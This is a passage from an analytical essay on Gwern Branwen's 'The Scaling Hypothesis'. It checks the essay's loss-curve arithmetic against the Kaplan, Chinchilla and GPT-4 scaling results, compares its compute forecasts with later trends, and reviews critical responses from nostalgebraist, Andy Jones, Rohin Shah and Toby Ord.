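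Another of Skalse's arguments comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one, which suggests that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts that can be rearranged. Neural networks may not naturally learn to represent things this way. The commenter asked what brains have that networks lack, since neurons don't seem suited to this either. Skalse replied that brains don't start as blank slates and probably don't learn by the same method as networks. Skalse found Fodor's argument persuasive but its conclusion suspiciously strong.

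As an example of memorising without understanding, Skalse noted that GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not find its way through a maze described in words, even one with only about five locations. The commenter replied that a person who can play chess may be unable to fold a protein, even after hearing the rules. That comparison is a little generous to GPT-3, because protein folding is much harder than a five-location maze. But the failure is evidence only about GPT-3, since current models can write out a long search step by step before they answer and may not fail such mazes.

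### Branwen's own doubts

Branwen called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but never found it convincing until he saw GPT-3's performance. It had felt to him like a magic trick, in which some information theory and a human benchmark suddenly turn into intelligence. Some of his doubts have held up better than others.

GPT-3 learned to pick up new tasks from a body of text that Branwen says would fit on a laptop. That answers the extreme form of the worry that learning to reason would take more text than exists. It is still unknown whether there is enough text to reach the limit of prediction, which is a milder form of the worry. Llama 3's training text was already many times larger than GPT-3's, and in 2023 Skalse thought developers were close to using all the text there is.

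The doubt that low loss might require impossibly large models has held up worst, because low loss turned out to need far fewer parameters than the largest models of the time had. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, on all 19 kinds of text tested, with a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters.

Branwen feared that the architecture might level off. Skalse gives decision trees as an example of a method that does, since they can classify 45% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 correctly but will never reach 99%. GPT-3's loss showed no such ceiling, and neither did the scores of the four Gemma 3 models on Ukrainian news. But a steady loss curve only partly answers the concern, because reasoning could level off even if loss does not.

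Branwen's remaining worry is that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition". GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt was evidence against the extreme version, in which models only memorise. Yet much of the models' lead over people seems to come from memory, and Branwen himself later argued that even GPT-4 relied mostly on stored facts and shortcuts. One remedy is to train on text that includes the steps of the reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes research in which models could not learn certain multi-step problems from the answers alone, but could learn them by predicting text with each step written out. People usually leave such steps out, so ordinary text may teach reasoning less efficiently than the pretraining thesis suggests.

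## What did the essay's loss curve predict, and did the gains continue?

Branwen could not say what a larger model would learn, but he could say what its loss should be. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he takes a formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Branwen then imagines a GPT-4 with 1,000 times as much compute. Its loss would be about 1.24, a fall of 28%, which he rounds to 30%.

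With an exponent of −0.048, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.895, a cut of about 10.5%. Three such increases leave 72% of the original loss. The formula has no minimum, so it predicts that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. No model could achieve that, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Branwen expected "harder diminishing returns" to set in eventually, perhaps after another factor of 1,000.

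The figure of 1.73 is a point on a fitted line, not a measurement. But the earlier trend, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), forecast loss very well. Brown and colleagues had extended it by two orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure. At GPT-3's compute, the earlier formula gives a loss of about 1.76, within 2% of the later line, although the two papers count compute slightly differently.

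### Nats and bits

GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats per token. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives that unit for GPT-3's curve, which it writes as (C / (3.47 × 10^8))^(−0.048). This is the same formula that Branwen uses, because (3.47 × 10^8)^0.048 is 2.57. Kaplan and colleagues also measure loss in nats.

GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 had "halved" the loss because he compared figures in different units. He read a perplexity of about 10 off a graph in the GPT-2 paper and took the base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits. GPT-3's figure of 1.73 is in nats, and in that unit GPT-2's loss is 2.30.

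The formula rules out a halving of the loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Halving it would take 2^(1/0.048) times as much compute, or about 1.9 million times. GPT-3 used only about 75 times as much as GPT-2, according to estimates in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by the research organisation Forethought. A 75-fold increase should cut the loss by 19%. That is reasonably close to a quarter, given that the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from different collections of text.

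Correcting the mistake helps Branwen's argument. He asks what another 30% fall in the loss would bring if a 50% fall had brought so much meta-learning and knowledge of the world. The actual fall was about 25%, so by his formula the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

### Two human levels

To compare GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token with Branwen's human figure of 0.7 bits per character, we have to convert it to bits per character. A nat is 1.44 bits and a token is roughly four characters, so the loss is about 0.62 bits per character. With the 4.3 characters per token that Kaplan and colleagues report for their web text, it is 0.58.

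| | Branwen's figure | Nats per token | Bits per character, at four characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.32 bits per token | 2.30 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 nats per token | 1.73 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 nats per token | 1.24 | 0.45 |
| Human level in the main text | 0.7 bits per character | 1.94 | 0.70 |
| Human level in a footnote | 0.86 nats per token | 0.86 | 0.31 |

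By this calculation, GPT-3 had already passed the human level given in the main text, and according to the formula, a model could reach that level with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Yet Branwen writes there as if models still had to improve by more than 0.4 bits per character to reach it.

The conversion is rough, but a direct measurement supports it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, lists GPT-3 at 0.624 bits per byte on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. This figure may be unusually low because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a similar collection, going through it nearly three times. The same table gives GPT-3 0.95 on chat logs and 1.37 on mathematics exercises. Token length also varies between kinds of text, and the people in Shannon's experiment were guessing different passages. A gap of 0.08 bits is too small to establish that GPT-3 predicted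 text better than people, though the Redwood experiments later found that it did.

The other human level is much stricter. It rests on Branwen's guess that GPT-3 has twice a person's error, so he halves 1.73 to get 0.86. He then solves

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

and finds that matching a person would take x = 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. In bits per character, this human level is about 0.31, only half the bottom of Shannon's range. The essay therefore puts human performance both behind GPT-3 and millions of times beyond it.

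Part of the problem may be a confusion between loss and perplexity. The benchmarks in the footnote are perplexities, and Branwen also calls 1.73 a perplexity. But a loss of 1.73 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.73, or about 5.6. If a person's perplexity is half of that, the human loss is 1.04 nats, and by the formula, matching it would take only about 40,000 times GPT-3's compute. Halving the loss instead gives a figure more than fifty times larger.

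### The dates in the footnote

Branwen gives two timetables for increasing compute by a factor of 2.2 million, after warning that he is extrapolating "irresponsibly". The first assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every 3.4 months, as it had seemed to in the 2010s. Developers would then need about 22 doublings, which he calculates would take 6.3 years. He gives the date as 2027, though 6.3 years from May 2020 is the autumn of 2026. He adds that most people expected the trend to break down soon, and that results like this one were a good reason to think it would.

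The other timetable is based on price. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, a model with 2.2 million times the compute would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. Branwen cites an estimate that better hardware and algorithms together halve the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months. After 14 halvings, or nearly 19 years, the price would be about $600 million. Branwen rounds this up to $1 billion and dates it to 2038.

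Compute has grown quickly since then, but not that quickly. Ord puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. OpenAI published its reports on them 34 months apart, which implies a doubling about every 5.6 months. He also cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, of fourfold growth a year, or a doubling every six months. At that rate developers would reach 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute in late 2030, with a run of about 7 × 10^29 operations, some 35,000 times as many as GPT-4. If the largest run in December 2026 were still on the fourfold trend, it would use about 9,000 times GPT-3's compute.

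Progress looks faster if you count better algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplied by the growth in compute itself, this makes "effective" compute grow about twelvefold a year. A developer on that trend would have passed 2.2 million times GPT-3's effective compute in the spring of 2026, slightly ahead of Branwen's schedule. Better algorithms would also cut the cost of the $10 trillion model to $1 billion by about the end of 2028, even if hardware got no cheaper.

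These dates mark when a certain amount of compute becomes available or affordable. They bear on human performance only if the curve keeps its shape over another six orders of magnitude, and there were reasons to doubt this even in 2020.

### Why the curve had to bend

Kaplan and colleagues had found a contradiction in their own results. Their formula for allocating compute efficiently put most of any increase into a larger model and little into more text. They also had a formula for the lowest loss that a given amount of text allows. With text growing so slowly, that limit would fall only as C^(−0.03), where C is compute, while the main curve falls as C^(−0.05). The main curve would eventually predict a lower loss than the text allows.

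Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, and warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 had used more than a third of that compute, and Branwen's imagined GPT-4 would have used 364 times as much as the crossing point. Branwen knew a crossing was coming, but his thousandfold extrapolation assumes it would come later than their central estimate.

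The next year, the trend appeared to bend. On a range of texts, the losses of DeepMind's models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but Gopher's loss, at 280 billion parameters, was noticeably off it. *Scaling Language Models* suggests that either Gopher had not trained for long enough or the trend itself breaks at that size.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* showed that Gopher had indeed been trained on too little text. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to find the best balance of size and data. They tracked the lowest loss any model had reached at each level of compute, varied model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted one formula to all the final losses. With all three methods, they found that parameters and text should grow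 in about equal proportion as compute increases.

With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text, whereas DeepMind's result suggests increasing each about 3.2 times. DeepMind's researchers attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which engineers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model and took losses from partway through as estimates of what a shorter run would achieve. But a run stopped before its learning rate has fallen does worse than one whose schedule matches its length, so these estimates made short runs look worse than they should have. In DeepMind's view, this led Kaplan and colleagues to underestimate how well a model can do with less text, and contributed to their conclusion that size should grow faster than data.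 They had also worked mostly with smaller models, many of them under 100 million parameters.

DeepMind then tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, with the same compute and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla reached a lower loss and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. A panel of forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early.

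### The irreducible term

DeepMind's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow. The first term, 1.69 nats per token, remains however large they become. DeepMind interprets it as the entropy of the text, which is the loss an ideal predictor would have.

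By this formula, GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its limited size adds about 0.06 nats to the loss and its limited data adds about 0.25. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio is best only for lowering the loss with a fixed amount of training compute.

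Branwen had expected models to "head to trillions of parameters". DeepMind estimated that a one-trillion-parameter model makes sense only with about 400 times GPT-3's compute and 21 trillion tokens of training text, and that a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 216 trillion tokens. More compute still helped, but developers needed far more text to benefit from it than the 2020 papers had implied.

The constant changes the long-range forecast too. If developers split their compute in the best way, DeepMind's formula gives a loss of about 1.95 at GPT-3's compute and 1.78 at 1,000 times as much, a fall of 9%, compared with 28% on Branwen's curve. No model or person could reach a loss of 0.86, since nobody can beat an ideal predictor. DeepMind's tokens and texts differ from OpenAI's, so the two scales don't match exactly, but the gap between 0.86 and 1.69 is much too wide for that to matter.

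The figure of 1.69 is an extrapolation. Henighan and colleagues could estimate the corresponding constant for images and video but not for language, even with GPT-3's results. DeepMind's researchers noticed that their best losses, plotted against compute, curved slightly, so a line drawn through the small models differed from one drawn through the large models. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed their data so that others could check the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the full set of DeepMind's results well, but that its forecasts get worse the further they extend beyond the compute used to fit it.

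### GPT-4

OpenAI tested such forecasts more publicly with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal company code that had been kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

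That is strong evidence that loss was still predictable nearly three years after GPT-3, at around 65 times its compute. However, OpenAI's curve included a constant like DeepMind's, which the curve in Branwen's essay lacked. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refits OpenAI's points with and without the constant. Including it raises the exponent from about 0.067 to about 0.12, and the share of the variation that the curve explains from 96% to 99.99%. An extra constant always improves a fit somewhat, but these points span ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the improvement is hard to dismiss.

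The same survey helps explain why Branwen's formula had looked so good. Nearly every study it covers finds an exponent of about 0.05 when researchers leave out the constant, and DeepMind's own data give that figure too. Over the range researchers had measured by 2020, a curve that levels off very gradually looks much like one that never does. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends treating a scaling law as a local description that may change outside the range researchers have tested.

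### Reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Branwen's essay names him as one of the few people who believed in scale early on. Other press reports that month said that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. It beat GPT-4o, the company's previous general model, on factual questions and mathematics, but OpenAI's models trained to reason at length did much better on mathematics. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute or loss, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell short of the curve.

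A model can disappoint users even if its loss falls as predicted. By DeepMind's formula, ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by only about 2%, from 1.83 to 1.79, and users might hardly notice the difference on everyday tasks. The reports are therefore better evidence about how much more pretraining was helping users than about whether loss had stopped falling.

Companies have released little about the size of their leading models' training runs in 2026, but DeepSeek's open models allow a rough calculation. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. The true figure is well below that, because each token passes through only a few parts of the network.

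*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached a loss of 0.334 nats per byte on recent text, the lowest of the models it tested. That is 0.48 bits per byte, against roughly 0.6 for GPT-3 on web pages. At four bytes per token, it would be about 1.3 nats per token, not far above the 1.24 that Branwen's formula gives for 1,000 times GPT-3's compute and well below DeepMind's supposed minimum of 1.69. These comparisons are unreliable because the texts differ and some kinds of text are easier to predict. The paper also warns that a lower loss on a different body of text does not give a better estimate of entropy. Still, these figures give no sign that loss stopped improving at GPT-3's level, though DeepSeek's designers had six years of better methods and data as well as more compute.

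### The scaling paradox

Ord accepts that the curves are smooth and that AI has advanced impressively, but he objects to how much compute, text and model size each improvement requires. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3, as in their graph, takes a millionfold increase in compute. Text must grow as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th.

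The usual graphs make this easy to miss, because both axes are logarithmic and the line runs from corner to corner, even though the horizontal axis may cover eight orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only half of one. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow faster than about the third power. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they divide the resources required by a constant factor each year but don't change the exponent.

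His measure of accuracy makes improvement look harder than it is, because it counts the unpredictable part of text as error. If you first subtract DeepMind's constant of 1.69, halving what remains takes about 90 times as much compute instead of a million. With the exponent from the refitted GPT-4 curve, it takes about 320 times as much. Those are still large increases, and they would change the total loss very little. At GPT-3's compute, for example, halving the remainder would lower the loss from 1.95 to 1.82.

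Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much a small fall in loss improves a model. Branwen claimed that the improvement can be large because "the last bits are deepest," and Chinchilla offers some support. By DeepMind's formula, its loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. But it did slightly worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

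Henighan and colleagues found something similar with images. As their models grew, the loss on small pictures levelled off near its apparent minimum. But when the researchers retrained the models to classify pictures, performance kept improving with model size. Larger models also did better overall on computer-generated mathematics problems. But on problems harder than those in training, a large model did no better than a small one that had performed equally well on the training problems.

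Ord himself gives much of the economic reply. In 2020 there was room to spend much more, as Branwen had also argued, and a big company could have afforded even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it. The benefits could grow much faster than the technical scores, especially if AI could replace a large share of human labour. Profits from one model might pay for the next until electricity, chips or text ran out, and eventually the models might be good enough to improve AI methods themselves. Falling prices help too. If prices fall by a factor of three each year, they fall by a factor of more than 200 over five years, even if this never changes the exponent.

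None of this makes the exponent less steep, and the argument now depends on what people will pay for, which can't be predicted from a loss curve. Ord also points out that humans become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so a far more efficient way of learning must be possible. Anyone who found one could run it on the enormous data centres that companies have built to train today's models.

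## How was the essay received?

Branwen's essay appeared during a dispute about GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he writes that OpenAI released the model to "remarkably little interest from researchers" and that the few public comments were "snidely dismissive". Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he described the consensus of May 2020 with the title of a blog post, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

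The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist worked with language software and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist (2020) complained that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown the power of very large Transformers when people didn't yet know about it, but "Now everyone knows". The paper's evidence that GPT-3 learned from examples also seemed thin to nostalgebraist. On one set of language tests, scores rose with the first example and then hardly changed. For arithmetic, OpenAI put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what the 50th could add to the first 49. In a more remarkable test, GPT-3 had to use invented words, such as "farduddle", in a sentence. It succeeded every time, but OpenAI ran only six trials.

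The post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who expect AGI and worry about it. The most popular reply there disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had predicted in its GPT-2 paper that scaling up would bring more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. Another commenter suspected hindsight and asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist answered that a simple extrapolation from models of up to 17 billion parameters pointed to better text prediction, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks. The two then disagreed about whether the jumps at GPT-3's size, in the same graphs of test scores, were real or noise.

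LessWrong readers disagreed about whether GPT-3 was "disappointing", and nostalgebraist had written the post partly to head off the hype that GPT-3 seemed certain to attract. Branwen may still be right about researchers in general, since the forum's readers were unusually interested in AGI. But he treats calling the result "obvious" as an excuse that people adopted after GPT-3 had impressed them, whereas nostalgebraist called it unsurprising within days of the paper.

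### The overhang debate

Opinions changed once people outside OpenAI could try the model. *The case for GPT-3*, published in July 2020 on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents it as a possible rival to Google for many searches, although GPT-3 still answered many questions badly.

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, published that month, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, went much further. Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people could have built transformative AI for some time but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When someone does build it, it is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared the world was in an overhang, and expected GPT-3 to prompt projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Jones was less sure what further scaling would bring. A model at 1,000 times the scale might design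 better algorithms and hardware, or it might be merely "HyperGoogle", after which progress would slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement.

Readers wondered why Google, which had invented the Transformer and had plenty of hardware, hadn't already built such a model. Branwen replied in the comments that Google's laboratories didn't believe in scaling, and his essay uses almost the same words about DeepMind. Someone else suggested that Google might be right, because a model can improve with scale and still not earn back its training cost. The reply was that even if this were 30% likely, the remaining chance of being first to a trillion-dollar technology would easily justify spending a billion.

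Another reader worried that Branwen had in effect written a persuasive case for other companies to compete with OpenAI. One reader whom the essay convinced concluded that much AI safety research dealt with a hypothetical kind of AI instead of the kind laboratories were building.

Nine months later, with no published model near 100 times GPT-3's compute, Jones thought the post had been rather shrill. Forecasts were still shifting, however. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defined AGI as AI that matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. It moved the date for a 10% chance of AGI from 2045 to 2035 and the date for a 50% chance from 2050 to 2045, but left the 90% date at 2070. Irpan's previous forecast was from 2015, so the change reflected five years of progress as well as GPT-3.

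### Rohin Shah's verdict

The most favourable early review came from Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving a personal opinion. In a July 2021 newsletter about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), Shah called the scaling hypothesis easily the most important hypothesis for forecasting AI, and Branwen's essay the best public account of it Shah knew of. A well-known method of forecasting AGI from the brain's computing power seemed to rely on the hypothesis implicitly. Shah also broadly shared Branwen's shock that so few people took the idea seriously, even after GPT-3 and the programming assistant Copilot.

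Shah saw little change in what safety researchers did. Short AGI forecasts had become more fashionable among them, but Shah knew of only three or four people who had changed what they worked on because they had changed their minds about the hypothesis. Shah didn't say whether the essay or the models had changed their minds. Shah thought researchers should draw conclusions from the hypothesis, including one about the relative importance of training data and training objectives.

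### "Impactful, but banal"

The most detailed criticism came from nostalgebraist again, in a draft written in July 2021 and published unfinished that November. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divides the argument of Branwen and other enthusiasts into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, without new ideas, so somebody will do it.
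2. The loss might keep falling until only the truly unpredictable part of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become more intelligent quickly enough, as the loss falls, for the gains to matter in practice.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three but not the fourth. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, developers will soon pay for it. If it takes 10^100 times as much, they never will, even though the first three claims are still true. The abilities people care about might also lie in the very last sliver of loss, too small to measure. Branwen's own idea that "the last bits are deepest" makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

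His evidence for the fourth claim is that GPT-3 is much more capable than GPT-2. nostalgebraist replies that nobody had measured the difference properly. An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end, but a prompt gives a language model no such incentive. The model predicts how a text will continue, and people's texts contain many mistakes. A wrong answer may therefore be the most likely continuation even if the model could produce the right one, so prompting underestimates what the model can do.

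It can also exaggerate the benefit of size. Larger models are better both at working out which task a prompt contains and at doing the task, and a test score combines the two. nostalgebraist preferred "ecological evaluation", the draft's term for fine-tuning the model on a task or making it part of an agent that learns by reward. Either method specifies the task directly.

The main evidence is a comparison with BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, a fine-tuned BERT-Large scored about as well as GPT-3 did with prompts. Either GPT-3 could do far more than it had shown with those prompts, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little.

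The comparison is less damaging to GPT-3 than it seems. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned for each task, usually on more examples than GPT-3 got in its prompt, though sometimes only a few hundred. And nostalgebraist thought many standard tests were too easy to reveal further progress. If so, we can infer little from similar scores about how the two models would compare on harder problems.

nostalgebraist also used experiments on translation by another pseudonymous writer, janus. When GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. It produced a blank line or another French phrase. A hundred pairs of sentences can't teach anyone French, so the examples must mainly have shown the model that it was supposed to translate. That weakens Branwen's case for meta-learning in translation. It doesn't explain every case, because Kirsch and colleagues later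 trained Transformers that could learn unfamiliar image-labelling tasks from examples in the prompt.

OpenAI's researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked about, while models with 3 billion had learned the order of the presidents. nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents and checked the probability of each next name. Even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its ten most likely. This suggests that the knowledge grew gradually with model size, and that a test counting only the first guess had hidden this growth.

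Branwen measured progress more practically, by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing to people. With the largest GPT-2 he read 50 to 100 poems for each good one, and with GPT-3 about five, sometimes three. nostalgebraist objected that this ratio ignores what the failures are like. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test probably knows half the material, but a language model with the same score may get questions wrong at random or because of their wording.

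By then the Tumblr bot had written more than 80,000 posts, and nostalgebraist had replaced its model three times, going from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist barely noticed a difference each time. Larger models made sense for longer, but their eventual mistakes seemed just as absurd. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore is killed but later appears in the hospital wing, and the text then turns into a film review. This is one reader's impression, though few people can have read as many samples.

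nostalgebraist no longer agreed with the whole draft by the time it came out, and added corrections. Researchers did have a better way to test GPT models, because a paper from March 2021 had described "P-tuning", which improves a prompt by training instead of by hand. With it, GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on a standard set of tests, although nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. The draft had also said that scaling almost never makes an ability appear suddenly. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

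The biggest weakness of nostalgebraist's draft is that two sections meant to examine the evidence that GPT-3 was more intelligent than GPT-2 exist only as notes. The draft shows that this evidence was worse than enthusiasts thought, but not that the gains from scale were small.

nostalgebraist forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate all the routine language work that GPT-3 hinted at, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it".

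The first half of the forecast has held up well, but the second looks plainly wrong in 2026, when systems built around language models prove new theorems and finish long programming tasks. These results don't entirely vindicate Branwen's fourth claim, since developers also train those systems by reward and let them reason at length before answering. But the forecast was about what larger models would do, and it did not allow for such results.

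### The attack on experts

Branwen devotes much of the essay to the people who had expected scaling to fail, and writes "All honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!" He says that eminent researchers routinely explained from 2014 to 2016 why brute force could not work, and that few had since admitted they were wrong. He accuses academics of reacting to large models with "disgust & anger, even, and denial". In a footnote, he accuses Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, of preparing excuses for the day a language model passed a favourite test of common sense.

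Branwen then describes at length what he calls "the voice of authority". People who speak in it urge everyone to stay calm, explain why things will stay as they are, refuse to extend lines on graphs, and never give a number that could prove them wrong. He heard the same tone in many statements from the first three months of 2020, and in a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the atomic bomb, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". Britain had already begun trying to build the bomb by then.

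Branwen's demand for written predictions is reasonable, but tone is poor evidence. Experts have also calmly dismissed many things that never happened, and he collects only cases where they were wrong. He also doesn't name the researchers of 2014 to 2016 in the passage, so readers can't easily check his account of what they said.

Critics of his argument did not necessarily object to his complaint that most researchers were ignoring scaling. nostalgebraist thought that people who weren't worried about large models often didn't seem to be paying attention, and that they shrugged at a simple recipe for improving machines "with eerie, physics-like regularity". Shah's summary repeats the complaint but leaves out the passage about the voice.

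Branwen was harsher in direct exchanges. In the comments on nostalgebraist's 2020 post, he compared its author to "Reviewer #3", the hostile referee of academic jokes. When nostalgebraist asked what he thought was the main significance of the GPT-3 paper, Branwen called the question a pretence and accused nostalgebraist of arguing in bad faith. Another reader found this uncharitable and uncalled for. nostalgebraist said the question had been sincere and ended the conversation. Here, at least, Branwen mistook a specific technical disagreement for the evasiveness he disliked in experts.

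### Later influence

Branwen kept promoting the subject. LessWrong's topic page *Scaling laws* lists his October 2020 announcement of a discussion forum for scaling research, which received 21 points from readers' votes, and his announcement of a bibliography a year later, which received 35. A 2022 post by nostalgebraist on the implications of DeepMind's Chinchilla results received 425.

The essay also found admirers beyond that forum. The recommendation site upcarta preserves two tweets about it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a textbook on neural networks, called it "very highly recommended" in April 2022. A year later the British technology investor Matt Clifford wrote that he had probably shared it "more than any other post". Clifford helped organise the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, so the essay had at least one admirer close to policy.

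Its academic influence is harder to trace. *AI Safety 101* and the AI Safety Atlas credit Branwen, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin don't. Introducing an interview in 2024, Patel described Branwen as a deep influence on the people building AGI, without saying which decisions he influenced.

Branwen wrote in 2020 that hardly anyone believed the scaling hypothesis, but by 2024 the idea was no longer obscure. In a June 2024 essay, partly reproduced on the blog New Savanna, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the expectation that scaling trends will continue for many orders of magnitude, and may lead to AGI, as "one popular view". They themselves see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", partly because scaling laws predict loss and not new abilities, a point nostalgebraist also made.

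The 2026 post is about an essay that Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher, published in December 2025. Albanie argues that intelligence depends mostly on computing power. In the passage that New Savanna quotes, he credits Hans Moravec for a 1976 essay and for the 1998 forecasts that Branwen uses. The passage doesn't mention Branwen, though Branwen's *'AI scaling' directory* lists a 2025 work by Albanie.

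Albanie thinks researchers have to see scale overtake something they know well before they believe in it, and doubts that hearing others discuss it is enough. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised vision networks when a simple system with far more pretraining beat them in early 2021. Many senior engineers had a similar shock only in 2025, when language models began to fix their code. Branwen's own conversion by GPT-3 fits this pattern.

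## How did its forecasts about laboratories, money and products turn out?

Branwen had high expectations for neural networks and very low ones for the organisations that could build them. His forecasts about both start from what he calls the hardware overhang, existing computing power that could train far larger models if someone chose to pay for it.

### The hardware overhang

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues largely by comparing budgets. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, while the Large Hadron Collider cost more than $9 billion, or 1,800 times as much. Particle physicists were asking for another $24 billion, and in the 1990s the United States had spent $2 billion on a collider it never finished.

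Branwen jokingly measures machine-learning budgets in "milli-Manhattan-Projects", each a thousandth of the cost of the atomic bomb programme. He estimates that scaling GPT-3 up 100 times would cost up to ten of them. At GPT-3's price, the run would cost $500 million, which is about 22 of them, since the Manhattan Project cost roughly $23 billion in 2020 money. The error barely weakens his point, because governments and large companies often spend that much on a single project.

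Supercomputers were another unused resource. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that they should have been approaching human intelligence by then, and concluded that something fundamental was missing. Branwen answers that nobody was trying, because no owner of a supercomputer would let researchers use it for years while they worked out how to train neural networks. As late as 2020, he had seen almost no deep-learning research on Summit, a leading American supercomputer, outside materials science and biology.

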